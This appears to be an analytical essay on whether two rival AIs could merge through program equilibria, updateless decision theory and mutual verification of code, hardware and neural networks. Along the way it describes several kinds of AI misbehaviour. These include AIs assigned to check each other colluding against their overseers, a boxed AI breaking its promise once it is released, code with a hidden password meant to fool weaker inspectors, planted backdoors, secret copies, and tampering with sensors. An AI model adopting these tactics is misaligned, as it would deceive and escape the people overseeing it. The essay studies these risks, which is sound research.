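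The work exposed an error in an exercise that Critch and colleagues had marked as easy. The exercise was about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other player will defect". Critch and colleagues thought the program would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but given enough room to search for proofs, it defects against everyone. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. So if the program defects, the statement it is trying to prove is true, whoever the other player is. By Löb's theorem, the program finds a proof of the statement and defects.

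Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when DUPOC plays against CUPOD. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate. The two programs look identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, which suggests that they would make opposite moves. But Critch and colleagues could not be sure that this symmetry extended to the proof system the programs used.

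Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system in which DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit on the length of proofs. In this system, swapping the two actions throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the programs must make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. If A demanded proof, as DUPOC does, and B trusted A by default, as CUPOD does, A would keep its resources and expect 72, while B would be left with 8.

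With the formalisation, Duclaux and colleagues worked out the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, counting each program's match with itself. The other nine depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. In these pairings, one program's move depends on its failing to find a proof, and the other program must prove that the search will fail. That proof may be longer than any the second program can check.

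### When agents know only part of each other's code

Most of the theory assumes that each program sees all of the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues also tested what happens when programs don't see all of it. They were studying collusion, because AIs assigned to check each other might instead cooperate against the people who assigned them. A and B would face the same question if they could only partly inspect each other.

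The experiments used eight programs: DUPOC, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, and four programs that test how the opponent treats other programs. A program scored 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

With full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups, with cooperation certain in one, impossible in another, and 61% likely in the third. In a simulation, 1,000 populations each started with a random mix of the eight programs, and programs that earned more than average became more common. All the populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one.

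To model partial transparency, the researchers gave each program a set of probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. They measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities removed. They also varied how cautious the programs were. At a caution level of 0.8, a program cooperated only if its probabilities gave at least an 80% chance that it was facing an opponent it would cooperate with under full transparency.

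Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. At a caution level of 0.8, with signals based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency, whether the signals reflected behaviour or the structure of the code.

| Caution level | Transparency needed, signals from behaviour | Transparency needed, signals from code |
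|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Handing over first is worthwhile for A only if it is at least 71% sure that B will keep the agreement. A gets 58 if B keeps it and an expected 24 if B attacks, compared with 48 from going to war at once. The 71% threshold is close to a caution level of 0.7, at which the programs in the experiment needed less than half of full transparency.

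The exact figures are weak evidence about real AIs because they depend on the choice of eight very simple programs and on an assumption about two of the undecided pairings. Under the opposite assumption, about 96% of populations still reached full cooperation with full transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold when transparency was partial. The experiment still suggests that cooperation may not require complete knowledge of the other side's code, unless the agents insist on certainty.

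Reading another agent's code can help only if it would reveal a betrayal. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other player sees, the only outcomes that single programs can sustain in equilibrium are those of the original game. For A and B, that means war. A could know almost everything about B's program and still be in this position if the part it couldn't see decided whether to attack.

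### Language models as players

Researchers have also tried the game with real programs and had mixed results. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. The organisers of a later tournament gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

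Language models are much better at reading code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Strategies that used randomness were harder for models to predict.

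If A relied on a reader whose verdict of "cooperative" was right 84% of the time, handing over first would be worth 0.84 × 58 + 0.16 × 24, or about 53, which is more than the 48 A expects from war. But this assumes that the reader's mistakes are random. The strategies in the test came from a public library, and no one had written them to fool the reader. B would have a strong incentive to look for a program that A would misread. Today's models are considerably stronger than those in the test, but that would help B write deceptive code as well as help A detect it.

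Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs to play against each other. They gave agents built on the model Kimi K2 one of three instructions: to maximise their score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to use deception where it helped. In each of a match's ten stages, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, and the new programs played ten rounds of either a prisoner's dilemma or a game about collecting coins on a grid. The researchers ran each match ten times.

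The honest agents lost a few points to the other two types. They mostly wrote defensive programs. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote programs meant to mislead. Programs relied on reading the opponent's code most heavily in the first stage. After that, the agents mainly responded to what had happened in earlier stages.

The researchers then used the scores to simulate which types would spread through a population. In the coin game, the pure score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. Reading code makes cooperative equilibria possible, but it did not guarantee cooperation in these simulations.

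These results are weak evidence about mergers, because the agents met repeatedly and could retaliate, whereas an AI that has given up everything can't retaliate. Agents may cooperate less when they meet only once. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark in which language models that were better at reasoning defected more readily in one-shot games.

### What a merger would still need

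In the theorems, the players and their programs are separate. A player chooses a program, hands the decision over to it and can't interfere afterwards. In a merger, the AI is itself the program, so submitting a program means replacing itself with something that will keep the agreement. The theorems assume both AIs have already done this.

They also assume that the program each AI reads is the one that will run, that neither AI can withdraw its program, and that both submit at the same time. If B could withdraw its program after A's program had read it, B would submit a program that matched A's, wait for A to hand over, and then switch to one that attacked. This would bring back the original defection window. If A could submit first and show B its program, A could choose one that merges only on terms that give A 67 and B 33. B would do best to accept, because war is worth only 32 to it.

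The theorems therefore show what A and B would gain if they could commit, but not how an AI could make its program binding.

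## The case for updateless commitment

After the handover, B could get 56 by attacking but only 42 by keeping the agreement. Rewriting B's program or shutting B down would remove the temptation to attack. The updateless view is that B would not need such measures if it reasoned well, because A would not make the handover if it expected B to attack. A well-designed B would therefore keep the agreement even if nothing stopped it from attacking.

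This claim conflicts with the two standard theories in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act that will cause the best results. Under evidential decision theory, it should choose the act that it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. Under both theories, B should attack after the handover.

### Paying after the coin has landed

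*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a game run by Omega, a being that never lies and can predict what people will do. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the player for $100 and gives nothing in return. On heads, it gives the player a prize, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid on tails. The player first hears about the game after the coin has landed tails.

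Nesov sets the prize at $10,000. With the $1,000 prize used in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, an agent that pays can expect, before the toss, to gain

0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450.

An agent that refuses to pay gets nothing whether the coin lands heads or tails. So before the toss, any agent that wants money would want to bind itself to pay. After tails, paying just loses $100, and an agent that reconsiders then will refuse.

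A symmetrical version of the game makes it harder to see the player as someone who made a good bet, lost, and should now refuse to pay. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then gives the player $1,000 if the player would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up with $900 for certain, and one that never pays gets nothing.

### Choosing a policy in advance

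*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) proposed a general decision procedure that pays Omega. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, the post appeared in August 2009, five months after Nesov's, and did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory".

Dai treats an agent as a program, S, whose input contains all its memories and observations and whose output is its decision. The world is a larger program that runs S at certain points. It may also contain other programs that always give the same output as S, such as an accurate prediction of what S will do. S decides as follows:

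1. It starts with a list of the worlds it might be in, each with a weight, and a utility for each way they could turn out.
2. When it receives an input, it considers every output it could give.
3. For each output, it estimates how all the worlds on the list would turn out, allowing for any programs that predict S.
4. It gives the output with the highest expected utility across the whole list.

An ordinary agent that sees tails drops the heads world from its calculation. S keeps both worlds at their original weights. Paying costs $100 in the tails world and brings in $1,000 in the heads world, so S pays.

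An updateless agent responds to an observation whenever a policy of responding to it looked best in advance. Dai gives an example in which such an agent, S, behaves just like an ordinary learner. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and before each draw S has to state the probability that the next ball will be red. The policy that scores best over all possible draw orders is to state the share of red balls among those still in the urn. S says 1/2 at first and, if the first ball is red, 4/9 next.

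McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a later version in which the agent chooses its whole policy before it looks at its input. A policy f specifies an output for every possible input. The agent calculates

EU(f) = the sum, over all possible histories E, of M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability it assigns to history E if it follows f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. It picks the policy with the highest total, then looks up what that policy prescribes for the input it has received.

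B chooses what its policy prescribes for the input "A has handed over". If A can read B perfectly, a policy of honouring the deal leads A to hand over and gives B 42, while a policy of attacking leads to war from the start and gives B 32. B therefore picks the policy of honouring the deal and follows it after A hands over.

### The driver who delivers first

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops a closely related theory, in which an agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. One of the paper's main examples, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure as a merger in which one side delivers first.

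An agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers a lift to the city for $1,000, which the agent can withdraw only once they arrive. The driver can't enforce the payment, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Once in the city, an agent that follows either of the standard theories has nothing to gain by paying. It knows this in advance, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it behind. If she misjudges both honest and dishonest agents 1% of the time, an agent that would pay loses about $11,000 on average, mostly from the chance that she wrongly drives away, while an agent that would not pay loses $990,000.

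A is in the driver's position and B in the hitchhiker's. One objection is that A has already handed over its resources, and nothing B does now can change that. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a comparison to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, though neither affects the other. If A has an accurate model of B, the model and B are related in the same way. So when B considers what would happen if its reasoning led it to attack, it should suppose that A's model would have reached the same result and A would have kept its resources, which doesn't require B to influence the past.

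Honouring a merger is easier to defend than paying Omega. A player who pays Omega on tails is $100 poorer and will never see the prize. But the hitchhiker who pays is alive because he is someone who pays. Similarly, a B that honours the deal ends up better off than it would have been if A had expected it to attack.

### How well A must read B

Suppose A reads B's policy correctly with probability q and hands over only if it predicts that B will honour the deal.

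- If B's policy is to honour, A hands over with probability q and B gets 42. Otherwise A wrongly refuses, and B gets 32 from the war.
- If B's policy is to attack, A refuses with probability q and B gets 32. Otherwise A hands over by mistake, and B gets 56.

B does better by honouring when

42q + 32(1 − q) > 32q + 56(1 − q).

This simplifies to 34q > 24, so q must be above about 71%. Below that, an updateless B attacks, because the chance of fooling A is worth more than the chance of a merger.

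A has to read B much more accurately than the same argument requires in the standard thought experiments. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. The player does better on average by leaving the $1,000 if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The hitchhiker should pay if the driver's accuracy is even slightly over 50%, and with Omega's $1,000 prize the threshold is 55%. A merger requires more accuracy because, compared with war, B gains 10 from the merger but 24 from a successful betrayal.

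*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) notes that philosophers often assume a predictor with 90% accuracy, which would be enough here, but adds that a person with some unusual trait might reasonably doubt that the predictor's general record applies to them. B could have the same doubt. The relevant accuracy is how well A can read B in particular, and a merger gives A only one chance to find out.

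The 71% condition matches the certainty that A needs before handing over, because the example splits the saving equally. A also gains 10 from a successful merger and loses 24 if B betrays it. Under other divisions the two figures move in opposite directions:

| A's share | B's share | Accuracy at which B does better by honouring | Certainty of B's honesty that A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 36 | 86% | 60% |
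| 58 | 42 | 71% | 71% |
| 52 | 48 | 60% | 86% |

A can make B more trustworthy by offering it more, but then A has less to gain from trusting B.

A's errors need not be equally common in both directions. For B to do better by being honest, A must be more than 2.4 times as likely to hand over to a B that would honour the deal as to one that would attack. A very cautious A can meet this condition, for example by trusting an honest B half the time and a treacherous one 10% of the time. If A always hands over, the condition fails under any terms that leave B able to get more by attacking.

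B's other temptation was to reopen the negotiations after the handover and demand 76. If A would give in, betrayal is worth 76 to B rather than 56, and the accuracy required rises to 81%. Updateless reasoning might help A here too. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who threatens only people she expects to pay, demanding $1,000 to prevent $1,000,000 of damage. If she mistakenly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse, being someone who refuses costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 demanded, so their agent refuses even after it has been threatened. If her error rate were above 0.1%, it would pay. If B knew that A would fight rather than accept worse terms, betrayal would again be worth only 56 to B, and the accuracy required would fall back to 71%.

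### Is it rational to be betrayed?

The boldest claim for this approach is Slepnev's, from the 2017 discussion of mergers. He held that two superintelligences would merge at once if both used the correct decision theory, even if one cared about people and the other about paperclips. On this view, agents that predictably end up with less than they could have had are not fully rational. Yudkowsky applies the same standard to betrayal. If everyone can foresee that A will refuse to deal with a treacherous B, B loses 10 units by being treacherous, and a superintelligence should be able to avoid such a loss.

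Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an argument from precommitment. An agent that follows causal decision theory would choose to bind itself in advance to pay the driver. If binding oneself is rational, they argue, so is acting predictably as though one had done so. Acting this way requires no foresight or special machinery, so it could save A and B some of the resources they would otherwise spend on building and supervising a joint machine.

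Many philosophers do not accept that the agent who ends up richer has chosen rationally. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A player who sees $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both. Schwarz considers this rational, even though most people who would do it find the first box empty. In his view, the game rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor cares only what players will do, not how they think, so anyone can get the money by predictably taking one box. Likewise, A doesn't care why B would honour the deal.

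In a related dispute, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) argued that if a decision rule leads to disaster only for agents that can't bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the rule. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) argues that this claim has surprising implications for other debates and should be rejected. If the claim is right, B could be entirely rational and still miss out on the merger because it can't bind itself.

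The dispute may matter less than it seems for predicting what AIs will do. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent using causal decision theory would choose to replace it. An agent that expects others to predict it does better by becoming one that keeps its agreements, so a B that could rewrite itself would have reason to do so whichever theory it began with. But an agent using causal decision theory would change only how it responds to predictions made after the rewrite, because it sees no benefit in changing how it responds to earlier ones. If A's model of B came from a copy made before the rewrite, the new B might still attack.

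Slepnev's claim is weaker as a forecast. When the critic asked how one AI could know that another used the correct decision theory, Slepnev answered that he meant only sufficiently rational agents, which he described as closer to a mathematical ideal than to people. Examples of less rational agents therefore don't refute his claim, but it remains unclear whether any real AI would be rational enough for it to apply.

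The theory is also unfinished. B has to work out what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output, even though that output is a mathematical fact and could not have been different. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for this and call it perhaps the largest open problem in their approach. They take as given which other events depend on the agent's decision. In a merger, this is what B most needs to know, because B has reason to honour the deal only if A's handover depended on B doing so.

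### Agreement without promises

If both AIs can reason about each other, they may not need to exchange promises. In a logical handshake, each agent does its part of a joint plan because it has reasoned that the other will do the same. A reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes this as a generalisation of proof-based cooperation between programs. Each agent models the others and acts once it is confident enough that they will all do their parts, which requires neither proofs nor identical code.

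The simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents that reason in exactly the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares give each player $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Because the players reason identically, they will either both cooperate or both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent therefore cooperates, although the players are in separate rooms and can't communicate.

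A and B are not twins, so each must rely on an imperfect model of the other. Suppose they decide simultaneously whether to hand over, using the earlier payoffs for that case, and each expects the other's choice to match its own with probability c. A expects a payoff of 58c + 24(1 − c) from handing over and 48c + 72(1 − c) from attacking. Handing over is better when c is above about 83%, and B's payoffs give the same threshold. This threshold is higher than the 71% for a merger in which A goes first, because each side now risks being the only one to hand over.

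Yudkowsky expects superintelligences that can make logical handshakes, or jointly build systems they all trust, to form a natural coalition that excludes people. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, its author allows that handshakes will sometimes work, for instance if each side starts out fairly confident that the other will do its part. But he or she thinks agents may avoid modelling each other for fear of losing bargaining power, which can lead to a commitment race. Another participant doubts that a problem with several players can ever be reduced to a problem with one. The 71% calculation makes that reduction by taking A's rule as fixed and working out only what B should do. If A's choice of rule also depends on B's, neither has a fixed policy to respond to.

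### No kindness to those who cannot read it

Soares has argued at length that updateless agents are not generally cooperative. A paperclip maximiser cooperates only when that produces more paperclips. If someone has filled Newcomb's boxes without predicting anything, the agent takes both. It also defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, since the rock's move is the same whatever the agent does.

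In Soares's main example, an AI that people have locked in a box offers them half the universe if they let it out. They inspect it, don't fully understand it, and put the chance that it will keep its word at 50%. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than their alternatives, so they release it. But they would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them. Since keeping its promise would gain the AI nothing, it takes the whole universe.

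The same mistake could undo A's reasoning about when to trust B. Suppose A needs to be 71% certain that B will keep the agreement. A knows that 80% of AIs resembling B keep theirs, so it hands over. If A would have handed over whatever B's own policy was, an updateless B attacks. A's decision has to depend on what this particular B would do, even if A is right about AIs in general.

Soares and Yudkowsky are accordingly pessimistic about deals between people and superintelligences. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on their book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, considers an AI that is still weak enough for people to shut down and offers them a share of the future in return for being allowed to grow. The article argues that the AI probably wouldn't value honesty for its own sake and that, once superintelligent, it would have no practical reason to keep its word.

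An AI has a reason to make itself readable if it can't get a deal otherwise. Soares thinks it has an even stronger reason to appear readable while planning to cheat, and describes how it might deceive weak readers without losing the trust of strong ones. It could hide a password in an obscure part of its code and cooperate only with agents that understand the code well enough to find it. A stronger A would find the password and get the merger, while a weaker A would see a program that looked mostly cooperative, hand over its resources, and be attacked.

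## What verification can and cannot establish

A hidden password is one case of a more general problem. When A inspects B, it learns at most what B is like at that moment, but a betrayal would come later and might depend on things A never looked at. To rely on an inspection, A needs answers to four questions:

1. Is the code B shows the code B runs?
2. Can A work out from that code how B will behave?
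3. Has B already set something up outside itself that will help it break the agreement?
4. Does B have copies or allies elsewhere?

A could have a flawless proof about B's program and still lose a war to a copy of B that it didn't know existed.

### Is the code on show the code that runs?

B could send A a harmless program and run a different one. Cryptography offers a partial remedy. B publishes a short fingerprint of its program, which commits it to that program, and attaches to each output a proof that the program produced it. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) points out that some methods for getting AI agents to cooperate assume that each knows the other's parameters, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. In practice, each would need proof that the other runs the parameters it has reported. In 2023 such proofs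 could handle networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with an overhead of 10 to 20 times the normal running time.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets an AI company commit to a model and prove that each reply came from it. Its main purpose is to assure users that nobody has swapped in a different model, but two AIs could use the same method. Pogorelec (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. That would hardly be practical for everything an AI does, though it might be for the few decisions on which a merger depends.

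Such a proof shows that a particular program produced an output, but it doesn't show that the same program controls B's factories and weapons. B could let the committed program answer all of A's questions while another program waited for the handover.

The proof system may also have flaws. In 2025 Succinct Labs and Nethermind announced a joint effort to verify the core of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. Gunton, writing on an Ethereum Foundation site, reports that the work established strong security properties for parts of the system but had gaps that were discovered only later.

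Hardware attestation is a less demanding alternative. A manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. A can check the signature, but it has to trust the manufacturer and trust that B can't extract the key from a chip B possesses. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from up-to-date servers by attaching cheap equipment to the memory. Sun and colleagues see a similar weakness in relying on a mediator to vouch for an agent's parameters, because the agent could bribe the mediator to lie.

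Joint construction, as in Tim Freeman's procedure, avoids most of these difficulties. But A and B would also have to make the chips together, or find a way to inspect chips someone else made.

### Can A work out what the code will do?

Even if A has the right code, it has no general method for predicting what that code will do. Suppose A had a checker that could tell whether any given program would ever attack. For any harmless program P, A could write a new program that runs P and attacks if P finishes. A could then use the checker on the new program to find out whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, extends this result to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none do.

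The theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but A can still check some programs and refuse, as DUPOC does, to cooperate with any it can't analyse. B then has a reason to write a program that is easy to prove things about, and to supply the proof. A computer can easily check a finished proof, even if finding it was very hard.

A programmer's choices can greatly affect how hard a proof is. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) compares two versions of a standard function that checks whether two pieces of text are the same. One version, compiled for a simple type of processor, has 14 instructions and 4 branches. The other has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because it uses special instructions to run fast on a modern x86 processor, the type in most servers. B might have to give up some speed to make itself provable.

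AI has also reduced the labour of writing proofs. A researcher at the security company zkSecurity has AI agents write machine-level instructions and a Lean proof that the instructions are correct. The idea comes from a 2013 paper that the researcher read some ten years ago but did not act on because writing the proofs by hand would have been so much work.

### What computers can prove about software

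Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its language model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

The proven properties are fairly modest. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 MB. They show that a program will exit normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own checks. They apply to a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. Most people run these libraries on other processors, as Anthropic acknowledges in a passage that Leip quotes.

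Within about six weeks, Leip's team produced a proof covering everything one small x86 program does from start to exit. The proof assumes a specific processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference with the program. The last assumption is reasonable for ordinary software, but A could not make it about a program whose rival might be trying to interfere with it.

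A result from Google DeepMind is closer to what A and B need, because it concerns security against an adversary. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove properties of the code that implements the Signal messaging protocol. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer can check, but people still have to trust about 26,000 lines that define the properties and describe how the processor works. A and B would have to study their equivalent of those lines with great care, since an error there could make a valid proof worthless.

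Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that nobody should call a program "formally verified" without saying which properties have been proved. The proofs need no review, but the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker do. Keles also thinks that properties become harder to define the closer software gets to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine, which has a precise job, and a user interface to the seat, for which there is no formula. "B will never attack A" is more like the seat, because to prove it, A and B would need a definition of "attack" that covered every way one AI could harm another, including ways neither had thought of.

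A proof can be correct and still leave a system exposed. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes running a verified version of the compression library zlib 105 million times on test inputs. The verified code had no memory errors, but the tests found two bugs in parts of the system that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on. A treacherous B would look for bugs to exploit in unverified parts like these.

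### When the program is a neural network

All these proofs are about conventional code. If a neural network makes B's decisions, A could prove that B's computer does the network's arithmetic correctly without knowing what the network will decide. Researchers have proved mostly narrow properties of networks themselves, such as that small changes to a particular image won't change how a network classifies it. The methods used for such proofs calculate the range of outputs that a range of inputs could produce. It is hard to see how to describe every situation in which B might betray A as a range of inputs.

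A and B could put the network inside a verified program that blocks any action that breaks the agreement. Leskelä discusses simple automatic mechanisms of this kind, such as a Soviet system designed to launch a nuclear retaliation with little human involvement. They are easy to inspect because they are separate from the agent's complicated reasoning. But she thinks they are too crude to represent most interesting agreements, and that an intelligent agent could arrange its environment to get around them. They also go wrong in situations their designers didn't foresee. For example, unusual weather has contributed to mistaken near-launches of nuclear weapons.

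The alternative is to understand the network. Leskelä distinguishes between networks designed to be understandable and methods for interpreting a network after training. A designer could, for example, build an AI from separate modules that others can examine one at a time. Leskelä doubts that this would be enough, because an effective agent's abilities are probably not separable enough to prevent it from using trustworthy modules for an untrustworthy purpose.

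Leskelä also points out that biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still can't explain most of what its nervous system does. A much more capable AI might likewise fail to understand another AI. But a reader replied that the map shows how the neurons are connected, not how strong the connections are. By contrast, A could have a copy of every number in B's network and run the network any number of times.

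In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not reveal, then had four teams investigate. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data worked out the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging for A, provided B is willing to hand over an honest record of its training. However, the model had not redesigned itself to defeat the investigation, as B might.

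Another reader of Leskelä's survey suggested that two networks of roughly human intelligence could test each other without understanding each other. A would run a copy of B in a simulation, give it a chance to betray A, and see what it did. But B might realise it was in a simulation, or make its behaviour depend on something A can't simulate. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a network can give it a secret trigger that no feasible amount of testing will find. For some simple types of network, even examining all the parameters won't reveal the trigger.

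These results favour building a new AI over inspecting an old one. If A and B train a network together from scratch, neither has an earlier opportunity to plant a trigger. Leskelä similarly suggests that an AI could negotiate through a delegate trained only for that purpose, while the other side watched the training. But she adds that carrying out the deal would probably require a more generally capable agent, whose intentions would be just as hard to verify as the original AI's.

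### Merging goals that nobody wrote down

The formula for a merged agent adds two utility functions, so each AI must have one. A commenter on Dai's 2019 post objected that an advanced AI might behave as if it were maximising a utility function that was somewhere inside a neural network and hard to formalise. A sceptic in another discussion thought that merging such AIs was no more plausible than merging two people's utility functions, and compared AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans.

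Dai answered that the AIs would only have to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their utility functions, not formalise those functions. They could then train a successor to maximise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. He conceded that they would probably have to look inside those parts to agree on the weights. One reason is that utility has no natural unit. If B multiplied all its utilities by ten, it would behave the same way, but its goal would count ten times as much in the average.

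The commenter's objection is stronger if an AI's goals are so entangled with the rest of its network that they can't be isolated. Dai replied that some AIs with separable goals would probably be nearly as intelligent, and that they could merge with each other and outcompete the rest. This reply depends on how much intelligence an AI would have to give up to make its goals separable, which nobody knows. It also implies that the AIs most able to merge may be ones that competition selects later, rather than the first capable ones.

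Defenders of mergers also argue that AIs which repeatedly improve themselves may come to represent their values explicitly, because this would protect the values from drift and manipulation. They add that two AIs could negotiate a successor with compromise values even if neither had a utility function to contribute. Either route would be easiest for an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips.

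### What B may have arranged beforehand

Suppose B rewrites itself to be perfectly legible, and A confirms that the new B intends to keep the agreement. Leskelä warns that A would still need substantial resources to make sure that B had not secretly changed something in the environment first. For example, B might have programmed a distant factory to start making weapons after the merger. B could then have deleted its memory of doing so, so the new B would be sincere and would pass any test of its intentions.

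This is a problem even for Leskelä's own definition of commitment ability, an agent's ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own. She notes that an agent could satisfy the definition and still not disclose processes it had started earlier that were no longer part of it. But she thinks requiring agents to hide nothing relevant would be impossibly strict, because even tiny differences between two agents' beliefs can turn out to matter.

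A jointly built machine has no hidden history of its own, but the site, raw materials and tools used to build it do, as do the resources that B hands over. For example, A might receive a power station that B had rigged to fail.

The successor also needs information about the world. Sun and colleagues warn that an agent that can't escape a commitment may still be able to falsify the information the commitment depends on. If the successor's program gives B its 42 units once B has transferred everything, B could gain by tampering with the sensors that measure the transfer. A proof about the program wouldn't prevent this, because the program would still be doing what A and B had agreed.

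### Copies and allies elsewhere

An AI can copy itself, so shutting down the B that signed the agreement may not eliminate B. Inspecting B's program cannot settle whether a copy exists elsewhere. A would have to look for physical traces, such as missing computer chips or unexplained energy use, and a copy kept on a small amount of hardware would leave few. Sun and colleagues note that AI agents are especially vulnerable to attacks in which one party poses as many, so an apparently unrelated AI might be B under another name.

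A hidden copy wouldn't have to be very strong to be dangerous. Suppose it has a chance p of defeating the successor, that the war again destroys 20 units, and that the successor, if it wins, divides the remaining 80 in the agreed proportions. B's goal then gets 80 units if the copy wins and 42% of 80, or 33.6 units, if it loses. Attacking is better than accepting 42 when

80p + 33.6(1 − p) > 42,

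which is true whenever p is above about 18%. At that point A can expect only 38 units, less than the 48 it could have had from war at the outset.

The agreement could discourage this by cancelling B's share if a copy of B attacks. An attack would then be worth only 80p to B's goal, so the copy would need a better than 52.5% chance of winning. But the successor would have to know who had attacked. A could hide a copy of its own and stage an attack that looked like B's to deprive B of its 42.

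### How certain A has to be

A does not need certainty on any of these points. It needs to be about 71% sure of B. If h is the chance that B betrays A without A detecting it in time, A's expected payoff from merging is 58(1 − h) + 24h, which exceeds the 48 it expects from war as long as h is below about 29%.

The 29% limit applies to the total risk from everything that could go wrong. If the four questions carry equal, independent risks, each has to be below about 8%. At 10% each, the total is 34%, and A is better off fighting. The limit also depends on how bad betrayal is. If betrayal left A with nothing, instead of a 30% chance of winning a war, h would have to be below about 17%.

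Verification also uses resources. Once the risk is low enough for a merger, A gains 0.34 units from each further percentage point of risk it removes. An extra inspection that takes 3 units from A must therefore reduce the risk by about 9 points to be worthwhile, so A would stop inspecting well before it had ruled out every possibility.

An imperfect inspection can also deter plotting. Suppose an honest B always passes, while a plotting B passes with probability m and otherwise faces a war. B does better to be honest as long as m is below about 42%, by the same calculation as for programs that sometimes cooperate without looking. If an inspection missed 35% of plots, B would have no reason to plot, even though the inspection would be too weak for A to trust a B that it knew to be plotting.

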